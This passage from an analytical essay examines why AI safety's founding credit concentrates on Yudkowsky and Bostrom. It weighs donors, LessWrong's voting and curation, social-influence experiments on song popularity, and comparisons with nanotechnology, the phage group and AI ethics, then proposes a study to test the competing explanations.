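Finally, grantees have a reason to praise the people their funders admire, especially when one donor provides most of the money. This motive is plausible, but there is very little evidence that anyone has acted on it. Ngo's list of eleven founders includes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, while the four shorter accounts in the count leave him out. Ngo could have been flattering a funder, or may have known better than outsiders how much Karnofsky did. Torres, who has no reason to please these donors, still singled out Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It also isn't clear that those two were the funders' favourites, because Open Philanthropy gave much more to OpenAI than to MIRI.

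This motive could matter more if AI companies' staff become the main donors. TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how much AI companies are worth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticizes the movement for growing too close to those companies. Both concern oversight, but the same dependence could affect histories. Amodei and Olah have a claim to founding credit, and they may soon be among the field's largest donors. If grantees flatter their funders, we should expect future histories to give these two more space than past ones did. They might deserve the extra space anyway, so historians would need to check whether writers who depend on Anthropic money credit them more than other writers do.

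### Did the money follow the credit?

Donors may have given to Yudkowsky and Bostrom because both had already earned recognition. The dates mostly support this for the large donors. By Muehlhauser's count, the two men's institutes were still the only major ones in 2012. Musk gave $10 million in 2015, six months after *Superintelligence* was published, and Open Philanthropy's large grants came later. Large donors therefore arrived too late to have created the two men's lead, though they may have preserved or increased it.

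The effect of smaller, earlier gifts on credit is harder to determine. Yudkowsky had become known on the Extropian list before the Atkinses paid for an institute in 2000, so some recognition came before any money. But Thiel's matching funds came in early 2006, and Yudkowsky began his essays on Overcoming Bias later that year. Donors were therefore paying his salary while he did the writing that made him much better known. Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's work in 2009, sought him out and became a donor. As in the cycle of credibility, recognition brought in money that led to more recognition, and small sums may have mattered most.

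Bostrom's book brought him fame first and large grants afterwards. But someone was already paying for his Oxford institute before that, and without the institute he might not have had time to write the book.

Giving a lot of money has not been enough to earn anyone a reputation as a founder of AI safety. The Future of Life Institute received $665 million in 2021, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2024. Yet none of the five accounts names Tegmark or the institute's other co-founders as founders of the field. This is probably because the gift came after the story of the founding was already familiar. If so, the even larger gifts from Anthropic's staff are also limited in how much they can change that story.

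The collapse of FTX offers a way to separate the two explanations, at least for recent reputations. The Future Fund's staff chose all its grantees before anyone outside knew that the company was in trouble. Most of those paid before the August date could keep their money, while many of those paid later could not. Like applicants on either side of the Dutch cut-off, the two groups probably differed little in merit. If the earlier group now has more citations, staff and mentions in histories, money helped produce recognition. The comparison would be rough, because the fund made grants for only a few months and other donors rescued some of the projects that lost their grants.

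## Tracing how forums and blogs shape credit

Most of the early writing on AI safety appeared on mailing lists, blogs and LessWrong. Readers and moderators chose which posts other people would see, and the rules they worked under affected whose names newcomers learned. Donors paid for some of the writing, but neither they nor journal editors decided who read it.

### How LessWrong ranks posts

LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down. A user's karma is the total score of everything they have written, and users with more karma have stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which can be worth much more.

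| Karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Two users with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel out the ordinary votes of twenty newcomers. But voting power grows much more slowly than karma. Someone with 500,000 karma has 5,000 times as much as someone with 100, but their strong vote is only about five times as powerful. One user recalled that the weights were partly meant to stop a rush of new members from overwhelming the site's culture.

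Users' own posts get a strong upvote by default. A post by someone with 100,000 karma therefore starts at 13 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. The front page favours recent, high-scoring posts, so the established writer has an advantage before anyone has read either post.

The Effective Altruism Forum uses a similar system, and its users have argued about it. *Revisiting the karma system* warns that concentrated karma worsens groupthink by letting a fairly small group influence what everyone sees. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user replies that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable. A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the Forum* was shocked that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's voting power. In practice the limit was lower, because nobody had yet reached 25,000 karma.

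Yudkowsky and Bostrom can't have gained their lead through weighted voting. LessWrong introduced it during the site's 2017 and 2018 rebuild, well after *Superintelligence* had made Bostrom famous. At most, weighted voting has helped established writers stay prominent since then.

Curation may matter more. Each week the moderators pick about three posts they consider especially insightful or well written and email them to subscribers. The email had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them opened it. Few academic papers reach that many people in a week.

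The site also lists three core readings. Two are Yudkowsky's collected essays, known as the Sequences, and his Harry Potter novel. The third is a collection of essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who is also on Ngo's list of founders. The site advises newcomers to read for a while before they post, and warns that other users may vote them down for not knowing what regulars know. Although none of these books is a history of AI safety, people who read Yudkowsky to join a discussion will know his name much better than Good's. Bostrom has nothing on the list, so his fame must depend more on other channels.

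### The same songs in eight worlds

Different early readers might have made different writers famous, but a forum has only one history, so nobody can check. Sociologists have got around this problem by running experiments in which many small groups develop separately at the same time.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment run in 2004 and 2005 with 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to any of 48 free songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest could also see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

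Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world and about 1,400 in a group that saw no counts. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, while the second ranked them by downloads, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

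*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the size of the effects. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all.

| What participants saw | Chance of trying the most popular song | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
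| Counts, songs in random order | About 20% | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Counts, songs ranked by popularity | Almost 50% | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the second experiment, the group that chose without seeing counts had a Gini coefficient of 0.19. Even the most equal of the ranked worlds had a coefficient more than twice as high.

Success also became harder to predict when people could see the download counts. Salganik and colleagues found that a song's share of downloads then differed more between worlds. Ranking the songs increased this variation by about another 50%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Bit by Bit's *Zero variable cost* reports that one song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. It ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing counts. Watts wrote in a 2007 magazine essay, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*,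 that a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging cancels out much of the luck, but real writers have only one world, so luck still affects how well their work does.

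*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, this false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

### From songs to arguments

LessWrong resembles the ranked worlds in some ways. Readers see each post's score, high scores bring more readers, and early votes affect what later readers find. Luck probably played some part in which posts became well known.

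The comparison fits the founders less closely. People don't usually expect a song to be right or wrong, but a commenter can find a mistake in an argument and explain it to others, so merit should count for more on a forum. However, nobody could test the central claims about superintelligence in 2000, so readers had to judge them partly by how convincing they sounded, which is closer to how people judge songs.

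Other differences suggest that a forum could be more unequal than the music site. The experiment used unknown bands, so it measured the effect of popularity without reputation, whereas a forum usually shows the author's name. Popular writers on LessWrong also get stronger votes, while popular bands had no extra say in how other songs ranked. Salganik and colleagues thought their experiment understated social influence in real markets, because participants couldn't share opinions and saw no advertising or press coverage. However, LessWrong's front page pushes older posts down to give new ones a chance, which could reduce inequality, whereas download counts on the music site never expired.

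How much people sample also seems to matter. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Those who saw download counts listened to 7.2 songs each on average, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the worlds seemed to agree more on which songs were best. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed because people listened to more songs. In 2000 a keen reader could get through most of what people had written about the dangers of superhuman AI. That should have limited the role of luck, even though the urn model suggests early luck matters most when there are few citations.

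A forum could run a version of the experiment by hiding scores and names from a random half of its readers for a day, then comparing how the two halves voted. The result would show how much reputation affects votes on new posts, but not whether another writer would have taken Yudkowsky's place in 2006.

### One writer's vocabulary

Yudkowsky posted almost every day for years, and his posts gave LessWrong's members many of their shared terms. He drew heavily on other people's work, including Bayesian statistics and the research on biases by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A reader who first meets such ideas in the Sequences may credit Yudkowsky with them. In 2012 Muehlhauser posted a guide on LessWrong that matched parts of the Sequences to earlier academic work, because he thought the scarcity of citations hid how much the two had in common.

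Some terms keep a person's name in use. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, but people still call the idea "Roko's basilisk", so it is hard to mention it without crediting Roko. Researchers at MIRI named the problem of how an agent can reason about one smarter than itself "Vingean reflection", after Vinge. "Friendly AI" has no name in it, so Yudkowsky gets credit for the term only if people remember that he coined it. A name in a term is a poor guide to who contributed most, since few people would put Roko among the founders of AI safety.

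Forums also favour people whose contribution is writing. *AI safety undervalues founders*, in which "founders" means people who start organisations, complains that the field's culture rewards "lone genius" technical work more than coordinating people. This is an opinion piece and may exaggerate. A plausible reason for the pattern is that someone who spends the year hiring staff and finding an office writes little for readers to upvote. That could help explain why short histories so rarely mention organisers such as Tyler Emerson.

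### Four practices and one community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that forums are one part of a larger system. Their 2024 study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. They approached AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a term from the sociology of science for the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Their study is a detailed description, based on what members of the community do and write, with no statistical test. As CITP, the Princeton centre where Ahmed presented the research, summarises it, they looked at four practices:

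- Online community-building, where forums draw people in and career advisers suggest jobs.
- Forecasting, where members estimate when AI will reach particular abilities.
- AI safety research, much of which circulates on the same forums.
- Prize competitions, where organisers pay for good answers to questions they have chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that these practices reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into one community. Its members then spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they still influence how people discuss AI.

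If this is right, a story about the field's origins could reach a newcomer through a forum, a career adviser and a prize announcement. The newcomer might take these for independent sources when all three came from the same few people. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this, and were more interested in the community's influence than in who founded it.

Their claim about a single community is harder to assess because they chose not to study parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth. Most academic specialties have favourite websites, prizes and people who advise students, so we can't tell from this study whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. People in the field also disagree more than the word "community" might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found that many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but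 that there was more opposition to such standard views than the interviewer had expected. This doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues' claim that members share values and ways of producing knowledge, because people can share those and still disagree about what will happen.

### The argument over insularity

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, is more critical of the same habits. It argues that AI safety researchers have built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work, and that ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field.

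Speed is one reason they built it. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which feels long to someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years. Familiarity is another reason. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than "a random person from the internet". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed the reasons researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy.

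Membership of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective sister site, works in a similar way. Even a researcher who works on alignment professionally needs "significant trust" from existing members to join, and can earn it by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

Insularity can give credit to the wrong people as well as reduce scrutiny. Transformer reports that language-processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, tend to reinvent existing methods. Someone who doesn't know the older literature can't cite it, and if colleagues on the forum don't know it either, they will credit the newcomer with the method.

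Commenters on Transformer replied that much of this was out of date. One said most researchers from the MATS training programme now publish at a main conference. Another pointed out that BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn to reach people outside the old circle, and doubted that academia would look any less insular in a fair comparison. A third thought fast-moving fields need to be insular. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article and said people in the field spend too little time checking their assumptions.

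None of these commenters offered much data, and some work in the field they were defending. They may well be right about recent years, but greater openness now has little effect on who gets credit for founding the field, because that credit had largely settled on Yudkowsky and Bostrom before most of these programmes existed.

Academic publishing may not have distributed credit more fairly, either. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* defends peer review on the grounds that almost every academic discipline has adopted it after long experience. But the editors of the *First Monday* issue that published Ahmed and colleagues wrote that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (reported in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). An early critic of AI companies might have found it easier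 to publish on a blog.

### How forums can spread credit

Forum posts have public dates, so if two people claim an idea, readers can look up who posted it first. Galileo's anagrams served much the same purpose. LessWrong also keeps a public log of comments that moderators have deleted. The record is incomplete because authors can edit their posts and often show drafts to friends first. A friend who supplied the main idea in a private note may leave no public trace.

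Readers can also dispute credit on the page where it appears. Anyone who reads Muehlhauser's 2012 history on LessWrong today can read the objections to it. A journal might have published such objections as letters months later, and few readers of the original article would have seen them. Comments can preserve claims that would otherwise be lost. Dai's account of why he left the problem to others, for example, comes from what he wrote in online discussions.

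Unknown writers have a better chance on a forum than in a journal, though LessWrong's moderators check every first-time contribution by hand, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*. Contributors don't need a degree or even a real name. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, first posted on LessWrong as "Yvain". Latecomers can also gain voting power. *Revisiting the karma system* was written by someone who had published fewer than a dozen full posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and already had a strong vote worth 5 points.

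These features make the record easier to correct, but people still have to read it. A student who wants to know who founded AI safety is more likely to read a short history than twenty-year-old comments.

### Posts and papers

Academics and forum members often credit different people for the same idea. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, posted "Goodhart Taxonomy", named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which classified four ways a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. A few months later David Manheim and Garrabrant published a paper that expanded on the post and cited it. People cite the paper as "Manheim and Garrabrant", which puts the originator second. Manheim earned a share of the credit by developing the idea, but a reader who sees only the citation can't tell that Garrabrant had already published the four categories alone.

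Something similar has happened with alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says Bostrom's works from 2011 and 2014 first described alignment as an agenda for preventing harm, separate from making AI more capable. Yudkowsky had been arguing for such an agenda since *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but mostly in essays and reports that he or his institute put online. Transformer, by contrast, traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky and describes Bostrom as one of the academics who brought the conversation to mainstream researchers.

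Two examples don't establish a rule, and some academic papers name both men. But it would make sense for academics to favor Bostrom and people on LessWrong to favor Yudkowsky. Academics find journal articles easier to cite than web essays, while people on LessWrong can link to either, and many of them read Yudkowsky first. If so, this could partly explain why histories so often name these two.

Researchers could test this by taking ideas that appeared first in a post and later in a paper by someone else, then counting how often academics and forum members credit each writer in the same year. They would need to include ideas by little-known writers, since Yudkowsky is famous enough that some academics will cite him wherever he publishes.

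## Comparing AI safety with other young fields

By 2015 AI safety had two prolific early writers, a close network, several rich donors and a busy forum. Almost every explanation of who gets credit for founding the field therefore points to the same two people, and more evidence about AI safety alone won't show which explanation is right. Comparison with other young fields can help, because they had some of these features and lacked others. For example, if one person got most of the credit for founding a field that no donor dominated, then a dominant donor isn't necessary for credit to be concentrated in this way.

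It is easy to make an explanation fit a field whose history you already know, so it helps to write down the predictions first.

| Explanation | Who should get the credit | When credit should concentrate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-man history | The people who were hardest to replace | Early, as others build on their work | Early researchers never used the founder's work |
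| Multiple discovery | Several people who had the idea independently | Late, if at all, once readers have forgotten the others | Nobody else came close to the idea |
| Matthew effect | People who were already famous | Soon after a famous person takes up the subject | An unknown person gets more credit than a famous one for similar work |
| Networks | Leaders of the group that trained newcomers | As the group grows | The founder took no part in the group |
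| Actor-network theory | Whoever the allies gain most by naming | After the alliance succeeds | Credit settles before the allies arrive |
| Donors | People the biggest donors supported | After the money arrives | One person gets most of the credit in a field with no dominant donor |
| Forums | Popular writers on the forum | As the forum gains readers | The same happens in a field that relied on letters and journals |

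Several of these could be true of the same field.

### Nanotechnology

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He argued that no law of physics stopped people from arranging atoms one by one. Many writers now treat the talk as the start of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asked whether the talk had influenced the people who built the field.

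The talk was easy to find, with six printings by 1962, but Toumey found only three citations of it in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. Eric Drexler, who wanted to build machines out of molecules, learned of it from a 1979 magazine article and cited it in the first sentence of his own paper in 1981. He published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. Yearly citations of Feynman's talk first reached double figures in 1992. By then two IBM researchers had moved 35 xenon atoms into place, and *Science* had published a special issue on nanotechnology. Drexler's book may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the rise, which came six years after the book and soon after those two events.

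Drexler's paper was at first cited almost as often as Feynman's talk, with 56 citations to the talk's 63 from 1982 to 1994. Toumey's totals imply that over the next ten years the talk had about 260 and the paper 73. Thirty-one articles cited both, which is 24% of those that cited Drexler and 9% of those that cited Feynman. These percentages differ only because the same 31 articles are a smaller share of Feynman's larger total, so they don't support Toumey's inference that Drexler leads readers to Feynman more than the other way round. Anyone who compares Omohundro's citations with Bostrom's could make the same mistake.

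Toumey also wrote to leading scientists in the field, and eight replied. Heinrich Rohrer shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanning tunnelling microscope, which lets people see and move single atoms. He said Feynman's talk had influenced this work "not whatsoever". Don Eigler, one of the two who moved the xenon atoms, had read the talk years earlier but said it hadn't affected the technical side of his work. Inventors have a reason to play down their predecessors, but the American patents for the two most important microscopes don't cite Feynman either.

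The talk did inspire some people. In 1985 two Stanford researchers wrote the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at the tiny size Feynman had asked for and collected the $1,000 prize he had offered. Caltech physicist Michael Roukes credited the talk with inspiring two decades of his research. Toumey accepts that people at Caltech may have discussed it far more than they cited it, and a citation count would not include those discussions.

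Great-man history explains the origins of nanotechnology poorly, because the people who made the main instruments barely used Feynman's work. The network explanation also fails, since Feynman led no group of nanotechnologists. The Matthew effect explains more, but fame can't account for everything, because scientists went on ignoring the talk for more than twenty years after Feynman won a Nobel Prize in 1965. A journal published his follow-up talk, "Infinitesimal Machinery", in 1993, and Toumey found only two citations of it in the main index.

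Actor-network theory fits best. Toumey suggests that people in a new science wanted a founding story quickly, and that Feynman gave them an early founding date and a link to a genius. Stan Williams, who led a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had spent about fifteen years distancing himself from Drexler, whose claims he thought had harmed the field. Feynman was a safer choice of founder than Drexler because he was a respectable physicist who had left the subject alone for most of his career.

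Conrad Schneiker, an occasional graduate student in Arizona, helped connect Feynman to the new instruments. In 1985 he began to argue that the scanning tunnelling microscope could do what Feynman had described. The next year he prepared a book that reprinted Feynman's talk as "The ORIGINAL NanoTechnology Paper". The book never came out, and few histories mention him.

Large donors don't explain Feynman's credit. IBM paid for much of the work on the microscopes, but nobody was funding Feynman to found a field. President Clinton quoted him in 2000 when promoting a national nanotechnology programme, but a biographer had reported in 1992 that nanotechnologists thought of Feynman as their "spiritual father". The field's scientists communicated through journals, books and conferences, but enthusiasts also had an online newsgroup, sci.nanotech, from the late 1980s, so nanotechnology is only a partial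 example of a field without online forums.

By 2009 the story was so familiar that Nature Nanotechnology (2009) had an unwritten rule against mentioning the talk at the start of an article unless absolutely necessary. People also defended the story, and one reader wrote in to compare Toumey to a dung beetle after Caltech's own magazine ran a shorter version of his argument in 2005.

### The phage group

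In the 1940s a few physicists and biologists began to study phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, hoping to learn how genes copy themselves. Their work became part of the new science of molecular biology. Max Delbrück, a German physicist, met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy, at the end of 1940, and they brought in Alfred Hershey in 1943. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) calls these three the nucleus of the phage group.

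Delbrück did far more to build his field than Feynman did. At first researchers used different phages and bacteria, so they couldn't compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria. The next year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), the course ran for 26 years and had more than 400 students. Of the 130 or so who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised researchers on phages or bacterial genetics. His first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people, but later ones drew hundreds.

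The group had a major donor from the beginning. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Delbrück a fellowship in 1937, before he had worked on phages. When he moved to Vanderbilt University in 1940, the foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. Rockefeller money also supported Luria, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*. After Delbrück returned to Caltech, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity, supported his project. As with the Atkinses' support for Yudkowsky, the first money came before most of the work that made the recipient famous.

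*The paradox of the phage group* (Creager, 2010) gives an example of how Delbrück's reputation helped other people get money. In 1952 James Watson lost a fellowship because he had decided to move from Copenhagen to Cambridge. The polio charity gave him another, thanks to Delbrück's strong backing, and the following year Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Watson later helped to edit *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), and *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun) describes that book as a collection of essays celebrating Delbrück. Watson therefore helped to honour the man who had backed his funding, though he had plenty of other reasons to admire Delbrück.

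William Summers's 2023 history spreads the credit more widely. It gives the three leaders one chapter out of fourteen and includes less famous members and researchers in other countries. But a historian can divide credit widely within a group and still give the group too much. Arun, who reviewed the book, wonders whether its subtitle, *The Founders of Molecular Biology*, undermines Summers's argument that no single group founded the field.

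Molecular biologists also claimed famous physicists as founders. *Molecular Biology*, a review of the field's origins, quotes a suggestion that the new science was "furnishing itself with such prestigious founders as Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger". This seems similar to Feynman's case, but there is better evidence of Schrödinger's early influence, because several pioneers, including Watson, said they had turned to biology because of his book *What Is Life?* (1944). The book also increased Delbrück's fame. According to National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Watson first became interested in Delbrück because of the "legendary figure" he found in Schrödinger's book.

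The network explanation fits the phage group well. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) bases its four stages of growth on the group. Mullins thought that a network needed leadership, supporting institutions, luck and substantial research problems to become a stable cluster. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) objects that he supported his general model with only a few unsystematic examples and didn't analyse how money reaches researchers. The second objection matters more here, because it leaves open whether Rockefeller money made Delbrück a leader or the foundation recognised that he already was one. The model also can't test whether a group could have succeeded without a leader, because it assumes that leadership is necessary.

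Great-man history also explains this case reasonably well. Early researchers used Delbrück's methods, treaty and courses, which affected their work. But his contributions depended on allies. Luria thought of the experiment that showed bacteria become resistant to phages by mutation, and Delbrück supplied the mathematics. Milislav Demerec, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, made the courses possible.

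### AI ethics

AI ethics is a closer comparison because it developed at the same time as AI safety and dealt with the same technology. Researchers studying fairness in machine learning held their first dedicated workshop in 2014. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018.

*Studying People to Study AI* traces AI safety's intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but in the next paragraph it traces AI ethics to the two conferences and to longer traditions of studying the social effects of algorithms. The same people wrote both paragraphs, so different writing habits can't explain why only the first names founders.

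Silva and Oduro don't draw the same contrast. They trace AI safety to a set of ideologies and AI ethics to 2018 and 2019 studies of discrimination in face analysis, internet search and health care. Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble, Ziad Obermeyer and others did this research. All of them have some claim to be founders of AI ethics, but Silva and Oduro cite them as contributors to a body of evidence. Neither of the two accounts singles out one or two people as founders of AI ethics, but two accounts are too few for a reliable concentration index.

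The two fields also publish differently. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. For safety, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to the subject, so they added papers from 35 labs and some individual researchers to an earlier collection. They left out blog posts, although they note that people often discuss the newest safety research there.

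This difference might affect who gets credit. A newcomer can find out what AI ethics covers by looking through a conference programme. In AI safety, a newcomer more often has to know which people and institutes to follow, which makes it natural to think those people started the field. Researchers in AI ethics also argued a great deal on Twitter, but they had no equivalent of LessWrong, where one founder's essays are core reading.

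The money probably came from more sources too. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others put $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. When Gebru started a research institute in 2021, several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, provided $3.7 million. Universities and technology companies have paid for much of the rest. But Omidyar and Hoffman together supplied most of the 2017 fund, and without a total for the field we can't say how much less concentrated its funding is than AI safety's.

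AI ethics therefore fits the idea that donors and forums concentrate credit, since it seems to have fewer donors, fewer forums and less concentrated credit. It also fits several other explanations. The field covers many separate harms, so it has no single founding argument that one person could have made first. It is also very young. Feynman's talk was over thirty years old when people began to call him the father of nanotechnology, whereas FAccT and AIES are only eight. Gebru is already one of the best-known people in AI ethics, and histories written in 2050 may well name her as its founder.

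### Whether donors or forums are necessary

| Field | Formative years | Usual founders | Main funders | Main means of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2000–2016 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | A few wealthy donors | Mailing lists, blogs and LessWrong |
| Nanotechnology | 1981–2000 | Feynman | Companies, then governments | Journals, books and conferences |
| Phage group | 1940–1953 | Delbrück, with Luria and Hershey | Rockefeller Foundation, then health charities | Letters, summer courses and meetings |
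| AI ethics | 2014–2019 | No agreed founder | Foundations, universities and companies | Conferences and journals |

Feynman became known as the founder of nanotechnology without a dominant donor backing him in that role, and Delbrück became known as the leading founder of the phage group long before the internet. So neither dominant donors nor online forums are necessary for a few people to get most of the credit, though either could make that more likely. To learn whether a dominant donor is enough by itself, we would need to look for a field where one donor paid for nearly everything and no founder emerged.

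Courses and papers may have done in other fields what the LessWrong forum did in AI safety, which was to teach people a founder's name along with the subject. Hundreds of newcomers to phage research took a course that Delbrück had started, and readers of nanotechnology papers saw Feynman's name in the opening sentence. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it would explain why such different kinds of communication led to similar results.

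These comparisons have serious limits. Nanotechnology and the phage group are available as examples partly because historians were already suspicious of their founding stories, so they aren't typical. The cases also aren't fully independent of AI safety, because Drexler's ideas were popular among the Extropians and he later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

"Founder" also means something different in each field. Feynman described a possibility and did little to develop it. Delbrück recruited people, taught them and set common standards. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did some of both, so a finding about one kind of founder may not apply to them.

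Participants also wrote much of the evidence. At the 1973 signing of the agreement for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the biologist John Kendrew said that it had all begun when he met three other men in Geneva in December 1962. *Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor* calls this an "origin myth". It had a date, a place and four founding fathers, including Kendrew.

### A study that could decide

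A larger study could test great-man history against actor-network theory's claim that people attribute a field to its founders in retrospect. Both predict that later histories will name only a few people, but they differ on whether those people's work mattered most at the beginning.

Researchers could use a list of new journals and conference series to choose 40 fields at random from those that began between 1985 and 2005. Random choice would bring in fields with no famous founder, which are easy to overlook. Every field from that period could have had some kind of online forum, and all are now old enough to have at least twenty years of histories.

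Two people would code each history separately, without knowing which result the researchers expected. As in a careful count for AI safety, they would copy each founding claim, note which act it refers to, and leave out biographies supplied by their subjects or their subjects' employers. They would also follow these rules:

- Record the year of each claim and whether the writer took part in the field's first ten years.
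- Mark claims that come from an earlier history.
- Count groups separately from named people.
- Compare only histories of similar length.

A second team that hadn't seen the histories would work out whose contributions people used in the field's first ten years. They would need dated messages, course lists and records of who hired or paid whom as well as citations, because citations alone would favour people who wrote papers over those who organised things.

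The researchers would then count the fields in which the person with the most credit after twenty years was also the one whose contributions early researchers had used most. They should choose the thresholds in advance. A result of 28 or more out of 40 would favour great-man history, and 12 or fewer would favour later attribution. If matches and mismatches were equally likely, each of these outcomes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Anything in between would suggest that both processes are common. By this test, nanotechnology would count towards later attribution and the phage group probably towards great-man history.

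The same data could show whether credit is more concentrated in fields where one donor gave over half the early money, and whether it is more concentrated in fields with a popular forum. Finding out who used whose work would be the hard part. Toumey needed forty-five years of citation records and letters from eight scientists to do this for one talk by one physicist.
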